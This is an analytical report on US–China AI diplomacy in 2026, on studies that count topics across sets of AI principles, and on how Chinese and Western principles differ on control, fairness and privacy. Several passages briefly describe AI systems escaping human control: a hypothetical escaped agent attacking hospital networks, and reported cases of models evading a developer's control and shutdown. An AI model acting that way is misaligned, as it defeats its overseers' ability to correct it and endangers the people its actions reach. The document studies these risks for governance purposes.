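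Officials held the first round in September, alongside trade talks in New York, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Trump did not sound interested in a result. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). At their meeting, Xi urged that AI stay under human control.

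The two governments then published separate accounts of their agreement. The American account is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese account is a one-page release, which Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) summarises. The accounts match on two points: the countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

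The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The fact sheet calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese summary and later Chinese accounts use "AI" throughout, so China does not appear to have adopted the term in practice. The dialogue is about AI in general, despite its American name.

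The incident channel is the most concrete result. Suppose an AI agent that a company in Hangzhou is testing escapes and starts breaking into hospital networks in Ohio. Chinese officials could use the channel to warn Washington within minutes that the attack was an accident, and perhaps explain how to stop it. Without that warning, American officials might take the attack for an act of war.

But Chinese officials would first have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to report, and neither government has published a threshold. They might also hesitate to admit fault or to reveal how the model works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington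 and Moscow, but a missile launch was easy to recognise, whereas a company may need days to work out that its own model caused an attack.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, raised expectations for the November dialogue. He said it would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)), and that the two sides would share testing methods. Shared methods would be valuable even without a treaty, because Chinese and American laboratories could compare results knowing they had measured the same thing.

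Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account reports no reply from Trump and does not mention guardrails, military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel.

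The American statements go further, but they come from television interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. The two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or very weak.

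Bessent described an understanding on military AI to CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him in three versions:

- humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

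These are different promises. Suppose a general orders an attack, and drones then choose their own targets without human approval. That would break the first version, because the drones make military decisions alone, but satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation. It would break the second only if each strike counts as a major action. Even the first version requires only human involvement, which an officer could provide by approving a list of a thousand targets in a minute.

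Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The two governments could have made it firmer simply by including it in their written accounts, as they did in November 2024 when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement also had no means of verification, but neither side could later deny having made it.

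| Subject | Chinese written account | American written account | Interviews and speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | September release, on "AI" | September fact sheet, on "SI" | Bessent: testing methods and human oversight |
| Incident channel | September release | September fact sheet | Bessent: prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| AI always under human control | November account, as Xi's view | Not reported | — |
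| Minimum guardrails | Absent | Not reported | Trump, without a definition |
| Humans in military decisions | Absent | Not reported | Bessent, in three versions |

Bessent's claim may be accurate despite China's silence on military AI. He had just returned from the meeting, and the claim fits what Xi accepted on nuclear weapons in 2024. Chinese officials may think the human control clause already covers the armed forces, or they may not want to limit their options in public. But a foreign government that wanted to hold China to the promise could cite only an American official's account of a private conversation.

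Rivalry also limits what the talks can achieve. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the military understanding would survive this competition. That is plausible, because the promise slows neither side down. A shared limit on training would be much harder to agree on, since each government would suspect the other of using it to catch up or pull ahead.

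Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the main unresolved issues, and reported no plan for a text on AI.

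## What studies of many principle sets have found

Since 2018, researchers have counted the topics that recur across hundreds of sets of AI principles. Transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy consistently rank as the most common topics, but the drafters agree much less about what these principles require. Most of the studies found little about AGI or superintelligence. However, most of the documents they covered date from before 2020, and some of the counting methods miss clauses about human control.

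### The main counts

Jobin and colleagues found their 84 documents through web pages that collect AI principles, Google searches, and the references in documents they had already found. They stopped searching on 23 April 2019. One researcher attached 3,457 labels to passages in the texts, and two researchers then sorted the 1,180 labels about ethics into 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half. Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in six.

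*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 well-known guidelines on 22 issues. Privacy, accountability and fairness were the most common issues, each appearing in 17 guidelines. Hagendorff noticed that engineers already had technical fixes, such as software that detects bias, for the most common issues.

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) has the largest sample, with 200 documents from 37 countries. Team members each read a share of the documents, and one person then checked all the results. About 98% of the documents offered non-binding guidance, and 4.5% proposed binding rules (some did both). The team also summarised an earlier study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, who found that all 36 documents in their sample mentioned fairness.

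| Topic | Jobin, 84 documents | Hagendorff, 21 | Fjeld, 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 71% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Accountability or responsibility | 71% | 81% | 97% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 81% | 97% |
| Human control or oversight | No separate category | 57% | 69% |

The gap on privacy, 56% against 97%, probably comes more from which documents each team chose and how broadly it defined a topic than from a change in opinion. The studies also share many documents, so a later study that finds the same five topics is partly counting the same texts again. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, started from two existing collections, one kept by AlgorithmWatch and the other by Zeng's team.

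Tidjon and Khomh (2022) relied more on software in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*. They inspected over 350 reports and websites, selected 100, and used Microsoft Excel to search for strings of letters. They found 521 occurrences of 33 keywords from 29 countries, although their list counts Amsterdam separately from the Netherlands. Transparency was again the most frequent. None of the 33 keywords refers to AGI or superintelligence, so the study can't show how many texts mention either.

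The newest count, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher labelled six of them by hand. A program called BERTopic then processed all 13, using a language model to turn sentences into numbers, grouping sentences with similar meanings, and listing the typical words in each group. Two experts interpreted and named the groups. Together, the two methods produced 157 concepts, which the team arranged into ten themes.

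*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) reports that mentions of privacy rose by 37% between 2018 and 2023, and mentions of fairness by 45%. This is weak evidence that drafters came to care more about either, because mentions also rise when documents get longer or there are more of them.

### What convergence measures

Jobin and colleagues reported a convergence on five principles, meaning that each appears in many of the 84 documents they studied. It doesn't follow that many documents contain all five. Transparency was missing from 11 documents, fairness from 16, avoiding harm and responsibility from 24 each, and privacy from 37. These gaps add up to 112, more than the number of documents, so in theory every document could have lacked at least one principle, though some surely contained all five.

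Broad categories also make agreement look stronger than it is. The team's category for avoiding harm covered security, safety, protection, precaution and bodily integrity. The 60 documents counted in it could have included one with a rule against biased hiring software and another with a rule against an uncontrollable superintelligence.

Jobin and colleagues found that sets of AI principles differ on what transparency requires, such as publishing source code, giving explanations in non-technical terms, or telling people that AI is being used. If a city used software to decide which flats its housing inspectors visit first, and told tenants about the software but kept the code secret, it would meet the last requirement but not the first.

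Some disagreements are harder to reconcile. Some documents call for larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while others call for giving individuals more control over their data, which would let them withhold it. Most drafters who discuss trust want the public to trust AI more, but one guideline warns against trusting it too much. Drafters also disagree about whether an AI system could itself be held accountable, or only people.

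"Alignment" has the same problem. Corrêa and colleagues put it in the same category as human-centred design, and quote IBM's advice that designers should align AI with the norms and values of "your user group". Safety researchers usually worry about whether a system will pursue the goals its developers intended, and whether those goals are good for everyone else. A chatbot built for fraudsters could follow IBM's advice and still harm their victims. The number of documents that mention alignment is therefore weak evidence of how many drafters were worried about losing control of AI.

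### How Zeng's team counted in 2018

Zeng and colleagues made AGI and superintelligence a topic of their own, which most later researchers did not. Their method had six steps:

1. They collected 27 sets of principles: 13 from universities and non-profits, four from governments and ten from companies. From each they took the titles of the principles, plus any comments needed to understand them.
2. They chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence. Each topic got a few keywords. For the last one they were "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence".
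3. They looked up each keyword in word2vec, a system that represents a word as a list of numbers according to the words that usually appear near it. Their version had learned from news articles.
4. The software ranked other words by how similar their numbers were to those of the keyword.
5. The researchers went down each ranking until they reached a word with an obviously different meaning. They kept the words above it, dropped everything below, and added some phrases.
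6. They marked a topic as covered if any of its words appeared in a set even once. A set's coverage was the share of the ten topics it mentioned.

The measure of similarity in the fourth step is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If "collaboration" is (3, 4) and "cooperation" is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "banana" is (4, −3), its similarity to "collaboration" is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. "Cooperation" would come near the top of the ranking and "banana" far below it.

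Widening the keywords revealed many more topics in the 27 sets. One set covered all ten topics. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while governments wrote less about accountability. The finding about governments rests on only four sets, two of them Japanese. Most of the 27 sets did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

### What keywords miss and what they catch

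That last result depends on which topic the team assigned each keyword to. It put "human control", "under control" and "controllability" under safety. The table applies the hand-chosen keywords to three pieces of text, two of which appeared after the study.

| Text | Keyword found | Topic marked |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, an engineers' association, 2017: AI should "always be subordinate to human judgment and control" | None | None |
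| China's Ethical Norms, 2021: AI "always under human control" | "human control" | Safety |
| US renaming order, 2026: "Super Intelligence" as the term for all AI | "super intelligence" | AGI or superintelligence |

The IEEE clause would apply to a superintelligence as much as to a chatbot, but the search misses it because the words "judgment and" separate "human" from "control". The search finds the Chinese clause but classifies it as ordinary product safety. Only the American order, which is about AI in general, counts as covering superintelligence.

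Tidjon and Khomh's search has a similar weakness, because its pattern for safety matches any word containing "safe". One South African principle in their sample includes the phrase "safeguards to balance AI opportunities and risks", which would count as safety unless someone removed it by hand.

People who read the documents also make mistakes. Hagendorff wrote that none of the 21 guidelines discussed existential threats or the danger of a malevolent AGI. The sample included the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risks, the Beijing AI Principles, which recommend research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence, and OpenAI's Charter, which is mostly about making AGI safe. Hagendorff ignored passing mentions in long documents but counted them in very short ones, and these three have fewer than 800 words each. The claim about malevolent AGI may be right, since none of the three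 describes an AGI that wishes people harm, but the claim about existential threats is wrong. Tidjon and Khomh, and Corrêa and colleagues, both repeated Hagendorff's finding about AGI without correcting it.

Corrêa and colleagues sorted their 200 documents by whether the drafters were concerned with short-term or long-term risks. They classed 47% as short-term, about 52% as both, and only 1.5%, or three documents, as mainly long-term. A document could count as "both" by discussing lost jobs, schools or the environment, so the percentages don't show how many drafters had considered AI that escapes human control.

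### Whose principles are missing

Jobin and colleagues could read English, German, French, Italian and Greek. None of their 84 documents came from an issuer in China, Africa or South America. Their search also ended a month before the Beijing AI Principles came out. Corrêa and colleagues worked in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Their sample has 58 American documents, 11 Chinese, one Indian and one African. They thought this understated China's role, since Chinese researchers published about 102,000 AI papers in 2019 and Americans about 74,000. Even Zeng's Beijing-based team included only one Chinese set among its 27.

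A country with no document in these studies may still have relevant rules. Corrêa and colleagues point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, which a search for "AI principles" would not find. The 2026 study by Golpayegani and colleagues has a different imbalance, since EU bodies issued eight of its 13 documents. It covers China only through texts that China and others accepted, such as UNESCO's.

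Almost two-thirds of the documents in the largest sample came out between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT, the Bletchley summit and the first laws on frontier models. It was fair to say then that most principles ignored AGI. That may no longer be true, and none of these studies shows whether it is.

The counts also give every text the same weight. In Hagendorff's table, a 75-word text from Microsoft and a 108,092-word IEEE report each count as one guideline. Citations give some idea of a text's influence. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined which guidelines Chinese scholars refer to, and found 110 academic works that mentioned at least one. The EU's privacy law appeared in 43 of them, its ethics guidelines in 40, and Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, in 37. China's national principles appeared in 21, and the Beijing AI Principles in fewer.

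### The main texts on a five-step scale

A reader can avoid some of these problems by recording what each text would have people do about AI far more capable than today's. The scale below has five steps:

- **Not mentioned:** the text has no warning about such AI and no clause that would keep it under control.
- **Human control:** people should stay in charge of AI in general.
- **Research or planning:** somebody should study or prepare for the risks of more advanced AI.
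- **Specific duties:** somebody should take definite measures against those risks.
- **Limits:** developers should not build certain systems, or should stop under certain conditions.

Each text gets the highest step that any of its provisions reaches, whether or not it is binding.

| Issuer | Text | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Specific duties | Strict controls on self-improving AI |
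| | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Limits | Prohibition until two conditions are met |
| OpenAI | Charter, 2018 | Specific duties | Promise to help a careful rival that is ahead |
| | Proposal of November 2026 | Limits | Developers stop at agreed levels until they show safeguards |
| Google | AI principles, 2018 and 2025 | Human control | Human direction, later human oversight |
| European Union | Ethics guidelines, 2019 | Research or planning | Regular assessment of long-term concerns |
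| | AI Act, 2024 | Specific duties | Developers must test for and reduce systemic risks |
| Beijing Academy of AI | Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Research or planning | Research on AGI and superintelligence |
| Chinese expert committee | Governance Principles, 2019 | Research or planning | Research on risks from more advanced AI |
| | Ethical Norms, 2021 | Human control | AI always under human control |
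| Chinese ministries | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Not mentioned | Rules on content and filing |
| | AI ethics measures, 2026 | Human control | Reviewers check that users can intervene |
| Chinese standards committee | Safety framework, 2024 to 2026 | Specific duties | Registration above a threshold, later circuit breakers |
| Chinese conference chair | Shanghai statement, 2026 | Specific duties | Guardrails for frontier models |
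| Chinese industry alliance | Safety commitments, 2024 | Not mentioned | General testing and staffing |
| OECD | AI Principles, as revised in 2024 | Human control | People can override or decommission a system |
| UNESCO | Recommendation, 2021 | Human control | Humans decide where harm may be irreversible |
| US federal government | Principles for regulators, 2020 | Not mentioned | Covers only narrow AI |
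| | Principles for agencies, 2020 | Human control | Agencies can deactivate a system |
| | Biden's order, 2023 | Specific duties | Developers report large training runs and test results |
| | Unbiased AI Principles, 2025 | Not mentioned | Truthfulness and neutrality only |
| | White House accord, 2026 | Specific duties | Companies monitor alignment and unintended hacking |
| California | SB 53, 2025 | Specific duties | Published plans to reduce catastrophic risk |
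| Summit governments | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Research or planning | Joint study of catastrophic risks |
| | Paris and New Delhi declarations, 2025 and 2026 | Not mentioned | No severe risk named |
| Companies at Seoul | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Limits | No development if risks stay above a threshold |
| Scientists' dialogues | Beijing red lines, 2024 | Limits | No AI that can improve itself without approval |

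Of the texts in the table from before 2023, only the Asilomar list and OpenAI's Charter set specific duties, and none went further. Ten of the later entries set specific duties or limits. The table lists prominent texts rather than a random sample, so the change may be smaller among the hundreds of less famous lists.

The changes have gone in both directions. The EU, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute moved up the scale. The Chinese expert committee moved down in 2021, when it dropped its sentence on more advanced AI, but the standards committee later went well beyond both of the expert committee's texts. American federal principles rose under Biden, fell in 2025 and rose again with the 2026 accord. The summit declarations moved down, from planning for catastrophe to not mentioning it.

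Some placements are debatable. Asilomar's principle 23 restricts what superintelligence may be for, which a reader could call a limit. It appears under specific duties because a developer that claimed a good purpose would not have to stop. The Seoul companies did promise to stop, but each of them chooses its own threshold and might never reach it. A high step also doesn't guarantee an effect. The Statement on Superintelligence is one step above California's law, but nobody has to obey it, whereas California can fine developers that break the law.

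### Should principles address superintelligence at all?

Hagendorff suggested in 2019 that drafters left out superintelligence because their technical expertise led them not to believe in it. He wrote that "real" experts found the idea of strong AI "rather absurd", and that the fear came more often from people without technical experience. That explanation looks weaker now that Bengio, Hinton and Yao, all Turing Award winners, have signed calls to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

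AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) makes a better argument for giving superintelligence less attention. It accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence receive while existing systems already need governing.

Part of their complaint is that people discuss AGI as if it were bound to arrive, so citizens are left to ask how to align it and are never asked whether they want it. This is a fair criticism of company executives who announce that AGI is now an engineering problem. It applies less well to principles that would limit development, since such limits would be pointless if AGI were inevitable.

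Loi and colleagues also distrust the kind of expected-loss calculation that Asilomar's principle 21 encourages. At a 1% chance of human extinction, the expected loss is 80 million deaths among people now alive. Including a trillion people who might otherwise be born raises it to about 10 billion, more than the world's population. No violation of anyone's rights today could outweigh a loss that large in such a calculation. They argue that these calculations look neutral but favour one moral view, in which harms can be added up and traded, over views in which some rights may not be outweighed.

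The 1% is the least reliable number in the calculation, as with principle 21. Loi and colleagues are right that probabilities based on expert opinion are different in kind from the odds of a coin toss. But governments plan for nuclear war even though they can't measure its odds either. Uncertainty about the odds is a reason not to base every budget on one multiplication, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk out of a statement of principles.

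Loi and colleagues also describe a less direct path to collapse. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, a weakened democracy may fail to cooperate with other countries, and countries that can't cooperate may be unable to deal with an existential threat. They think this path is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though they acknowledge that showing a bias against such long chains would take more research. If they are right, an ordinary principle on surveillance or free elections also protects against long-term risk, but the scale above does not count this.

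They suspect that companies like talking about extinction because it costs them nothing: their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. That may be true of a one-sentence warning, but it is not true of a prohibition on superintelligence, or of a law that makes a developer publish its safety plans and fines it for breaking them.

The main argument for planning early is that solutions take time. Loi and colleagues quote the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them, so some solutions "need to be started well in advance". Zeng and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018. The EU, for example, will have taken more than eight years to turn its experts' advice on human oversight into a binding rule for hiring software. If a rule on loss of control took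 as long, and drafters waited for undeniable evidence before starting, it could take effect more than eight years after that evidence appeared.

Much of the dispute is about whether attention to superintelligence crowds out everything else. Hagendorff's table provides limited evidence on this. The Asilomar list has five longer-term principles and still covers 12 of the 22 ordinary issues, more than the average of 9.1 for industry guidelines and 10.5 for scientific ones. OpenAI's Charter, which is mostly about AGI, covers four, the fewest of all. A list can therefore cover both long-term and ordinary issues, though a drafter who starts from AGI may not do so. Loi and colleagues also worry about money, which the table doesn't measure. They cite $336 million that one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research.

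Drafters can avoid part of the argument if, like California's law, they describe behaviour such as evading a developer's control instead of naming AGI. When AlgorithmWatch published its paper in September 2025, such behaviour could still seem remote. A year later, China's standards committee was citing real cases, so a clause on shutdown now meets AlgorithmWatch's demand for evidence of present problems. Describing behaviour is not enough for a ban on building superintelligence, however, because the ban would have to define superintelligence.

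## How Chinese and Western principles differ in scope, wording and enforcement

Chinese and Western AI principles share most of their headings. They differ more in whether they restrain the state, what drafters meant by words such as "safe" and "controllable", and which principles regulators have backed with penalties. These differences vary by year and issuer, and some well-known claims about them are no longer true.

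### Studies of China, the EU and the United States

*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (Fung and Etienne, 2021) compares the eight principles that China's expert committee published in 2019 with the EU expert group's seven requirements. It concludes that the Chinese list gives developers goals to work towards, while the European list sets conditions that AI has to meet. For example, the EU group wrote that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee wrote that developers should "eliminate prejudices and discriminations as much as possible". The EU group also required transparent processes, while the Chinese committee asked for continuous improvement in transparency.

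The contrast is weaker than it looks. The EU guidelines were advice, so their "must" was not binding. The EU group also asked for decisions to be explained only as far as possible.

Fung and Etienne attributed the difference to Confucian trust in virtuous rulers, the Enlightenment's concern for individuals, and Western films about murderous robots. Two texts are too few to test this explanation. They also gave a counterexample themselves, since Japan has a similar Confucian heritage but its people trust their government less than people in many EU countries do. Confucianism also can't explain why official Chinese texts changed so much between 2019 and 2026. Fung and Etienne wrote that Chinese AI governance does not address "what AI might become", although the last of the eight principles calls for research on risks from more advanced AI. They also expected China to wait until AI had done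 serious harm before regulating it broadly. China still has no general AI law, but its rules on generative AI took effect less than nine months after ChatGPT came out.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) compares strategies instead of principles. It examines each government's aims, how it promotes AI, and whom its policies are meant to benefit. It finds that China focused mainly on innovation, with a later emphasis on "common prosperity", and that the EU focused on protecting fundamental rights. The choice of documents probably accounts for some of the difference, because China's main AI strategy, from 2017, is largely a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and so was bound to stress innovation.

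For *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) used software to find the most distinctive words in American and Chinese policy documents. They scored words by a measure called tf-idf, which in its usual form is

score = f × ln(N ÷ n),

where f is the word's share of the document, N is the number of texts in a reference collection, and n is the number of those texts that contain the word. Suppose "innovation" makes up 1% of a document and appears in 10 of 1,000 reference texts. Its score is 0.01 × ln(100) ≈ 0.046. The word "the" may make up 6% of the document, but it appears in all 1,000 texts, so its score is 0.06 × ln(1) = 0.

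Hine and Floridi listed the top 20 words in each document. Seven words made the top 20 in at least 75% of the national Chinese documents, and none did in the American ones, so they judged the Chinese documents more consistent. But they had only four national Chinese documents and 16 American ones, so a word could reach 75% by making the top 20 in three Chinese documents, while it needed 12 American documents, which were written under three presidents.

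The finding about rivalry is more convincing. The full report of an American commission on AI and national security mentioned China 205 times. Only one of the national Chinese documents mentioned America. It did so eight times, usually alongside the EU or Japan or in connection with an American standards institute. American documents also changed with the president. Two research plans from Trump's first term used "American" and "leadership" significantly more often than the Obama-era plan they were based on.

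In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues focused on whether the differences prevent cooperation. Drawing on earlier research and a 2019 workshop with academics from Britain, China and Japan, they argued that people often underestimate how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding rather than real disagreement. For example, many Westerners believed that China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score, when it was made up of separate schemes. Chinese observers often assumed that the United States represented the whole of the West.

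ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also argued that governments can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a treaty required developers to be able to shut down any model they train. A European government might support it to protect its citizens, and China's government might support it to stop a powerful system from escaping the Communist Party's authority. Some philosophers object that such agreements have too little substance to mean much. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a rule with several independent justifications is more robust. That is convincing for the shutdown rule, because both governments want to be able to shut models down, but less so for a treaty on "safe" chatbots, since they would disagree about which answers were unsafe. The paper also doesn't measure how much mistrust comes from misunderstanding, and academics who attend a workshop on cooperation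 probably already believe in it.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is much more sceptical. It disputes that the safety commitments 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 show a consensus with foreign developers. Ten of the 17 had also contributed to a national standard that puts political content at the top of its list of risks. The researcher also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's named some and added government-sponsored ones. The test covered only three models, but the standard itself is strong evidence for the paper's argument.

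Some of these researchers were close to the texts they compared. Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote the comparisons of China with the EU and with the United States, was a member of the EU's expert group. Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the paper on cooperation, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. All four academic studies predate ChatGPT. Three compare China with only the EU or only the United States. A separate paper, *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021), compares the EU with the United States. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues grouped Europe with North America but noted that the two differ on privacy.

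### Scope: authors, the state and the economy

Companies helped write both Chinese and Western principles. MERICS counted two executives among the seven members of China's expert committee, one from the online retailer JD.com and one from Megvii, which makes face recognition systems. Half of the 52 members of the EU's group came from companies or their lobbies.

Public disagreement over AI principles is much freer in the EU than in China. Thomas Metzinger helped write the EU guidelines and could then attack them in a newspaper. According to MERICS, Chinese academics and companies debate AI ethics, but within strict limits set by the party-state. A Chinese committee member who said publicly that China's principles were too easy on the police would take a much greater risk than Metzinger did.

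The Chinese documents also contain fewer independent views than their number suggests. Hine and Floridi compared local AI plans with a national plan from 2017 and found 418 similar passages. Shenzhen and Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, had both copied a section on healthcare research. A match could be as short as four Chinese characters, the length of the term for "artificial intelligence", so many of the 418 are probably stock phrases. But the long copied sections support Hine and Floridi's suspicion that some local officials were mainly displaying loyalty.

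China's ethical norms of 2021 are voluntary and apply to officials as well as companies. Its binding rules on algorithms and generative AI carry penalties, but they apply to companies and others that provide services, and so mostly exclude the state. The EU's AI Act binds police forces and welfare offices but exempts military AI. The American order of 2020 covers civilian agencies, and the Defense Department has its own five principles, the only ones compared here that were written for armed forces.

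ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reported that China supported a ban on using autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but not on developing or producing them. The United States, Britain and France opposed any ban. Although China's position sounds stricter, it would let a country stockpile the weapons, and its rivals would have to rely on its promise never to use them.

Economic development is more prominent in the Chinese principles than in Western ones. The EU's seven requirements contain nothing quite like the Chinese committee's principle on modernising industry and helping poorer regions, although the EU pursues similar aims through other policies. But the OECD's recommendations to governments are mostly about growth, and the White House told American regulators in 2020 to avoid holding back innovation.

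Concern about jobs is even more widely shared. The Obama administration published a report on automation and the labour market in 2016, the Beijing AI Principles urged caution about applications with huge effects on employment, and the EU group asked developers to consider effects on work. The bluntest official warning may be in the 2025 version of China's safety framework, which Sheehan and Singer quote as predicting "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

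### Human control, fairness and privacy side by side

| Principle | China | European Union | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" (2021) | People can make informed choices and step in when a system goes wrong (2019) | Agencies can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system (2020) |
| Fairness | "Eliminate prejudices and discriminations as much as possible" (2019) | AI "must be fair", avoid unfair bias and work for people with disabilities (2019) | Protection from algorithmic discrimination (2022, since abandoned); no slant towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (2025) |
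| Privacy | "Respect and protect personal privacy" (2019) | Developers protect personal data and check its quality (2019) | Data privacy (2022, since abandoned) |

China has the strongest sentence on human control, because it covers all AI at all times, while the American wording covers only the government's own systems. But the European and American texts are clearer about what a person should be able to do. An inspector could check whether an agency can deactivate its fraud detection software, but would have to define "under human control" before checking the Chinese clause.

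Suppose a bank's software rejects women more often than men with the same income, and also rejects most applicants from Gansu, a poor inland province. The Chinese principles on fairness cover both faults, because they deal with regional gaps as well as discrimination. The EU requirements clearly cover the bias against women, but a bias against a poor region would be harder to fit under them. However, Fung and Etienne point out that the EU group named characteristics such as gender, ethnicity and disability. The Chinese principles are more general, so a member of an ethnic minority has less specific wording to rely on.

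The American position on fairness has changed the most. The Obama administration wanted AI to be developed "by and for diverse populations" (quoted in Hine and Floridi). By 2025 the federal government was refusing to buy language models whose answers favour diversity programmes. A comparison of China and the United States on fairness could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the year it covers.

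On privacy, the Chinese and European wording is similar, but Fung and Etienne note that only the European rules protect personal data from the state as well as from companies. They compare the Chinese state's access to personal data to parents' access to their children's, but their claim that Chinese citizens readily accept it is too simple. MERICS reported fierce opposition on social media when the head of Baidu said in 2018 that Chinese people would trade privacy for convenience. A year later, a visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over face recognition at its gates, and won.

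### What translation hides

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose between them each time. The English version of the "AI Safety Governance Framework" from TC260, the standards committee, translates *anquan* as "safety" in the title but as "security" in the first principle, which puts "equal emphasis on development and security".

Chinese experts can distinguish between the two meanings of *anquan*, "safety" and "security". *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) lists "security and privacy" and "safety and reliability" as separate principles. But official documents often use the word without clarification, and it can also cover the political security of the state.

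The standard that China Media Project examined requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 *anquan* risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and to update them every month. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped to draft the standard, treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power. A foreign buyer who hears that a Chinese model has passed a "safety" test should ask which risks the test covered, because the model may have passed by giving the official line on Taiwan, and the developer may never have checked whether it would copy itself.

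In English, a change of wording can suggest a bigger change of policy than there was. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so a Chinese translation could use the same name for both.

The heading of China's fifth principle is *anquan kekong*. DigiChina translated this as "security and controllability", MERICS wrote "safety" instead of "security", and Fung and Etienne wrote "safe and controllable". *Kekong* means "controllable" and, like the English word, doesn't specify who is in control. In Chinese technology policy, *anquan kekong* has often meant that China, not a foreign supplier, should control important equipment. A reader who knows only the English may take the heading to be about machines escaping human control, when a Chinese official could also have had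 imported chips in mind.

The texts differ on who controls an AI system. Under the 2021 norms, users can stop a system, and under the 2026 ethics review rules, they should be able to intervene in its basic operation. The safety framework reserves the final decision for "humans" without specifying which ones. The content rules give control to the regulator. In practice, the state and the company have much more control over a Chinese chatbot than its user does. If it refuses to discuss Uyghur culture, the user can close the app but can't make it answer.

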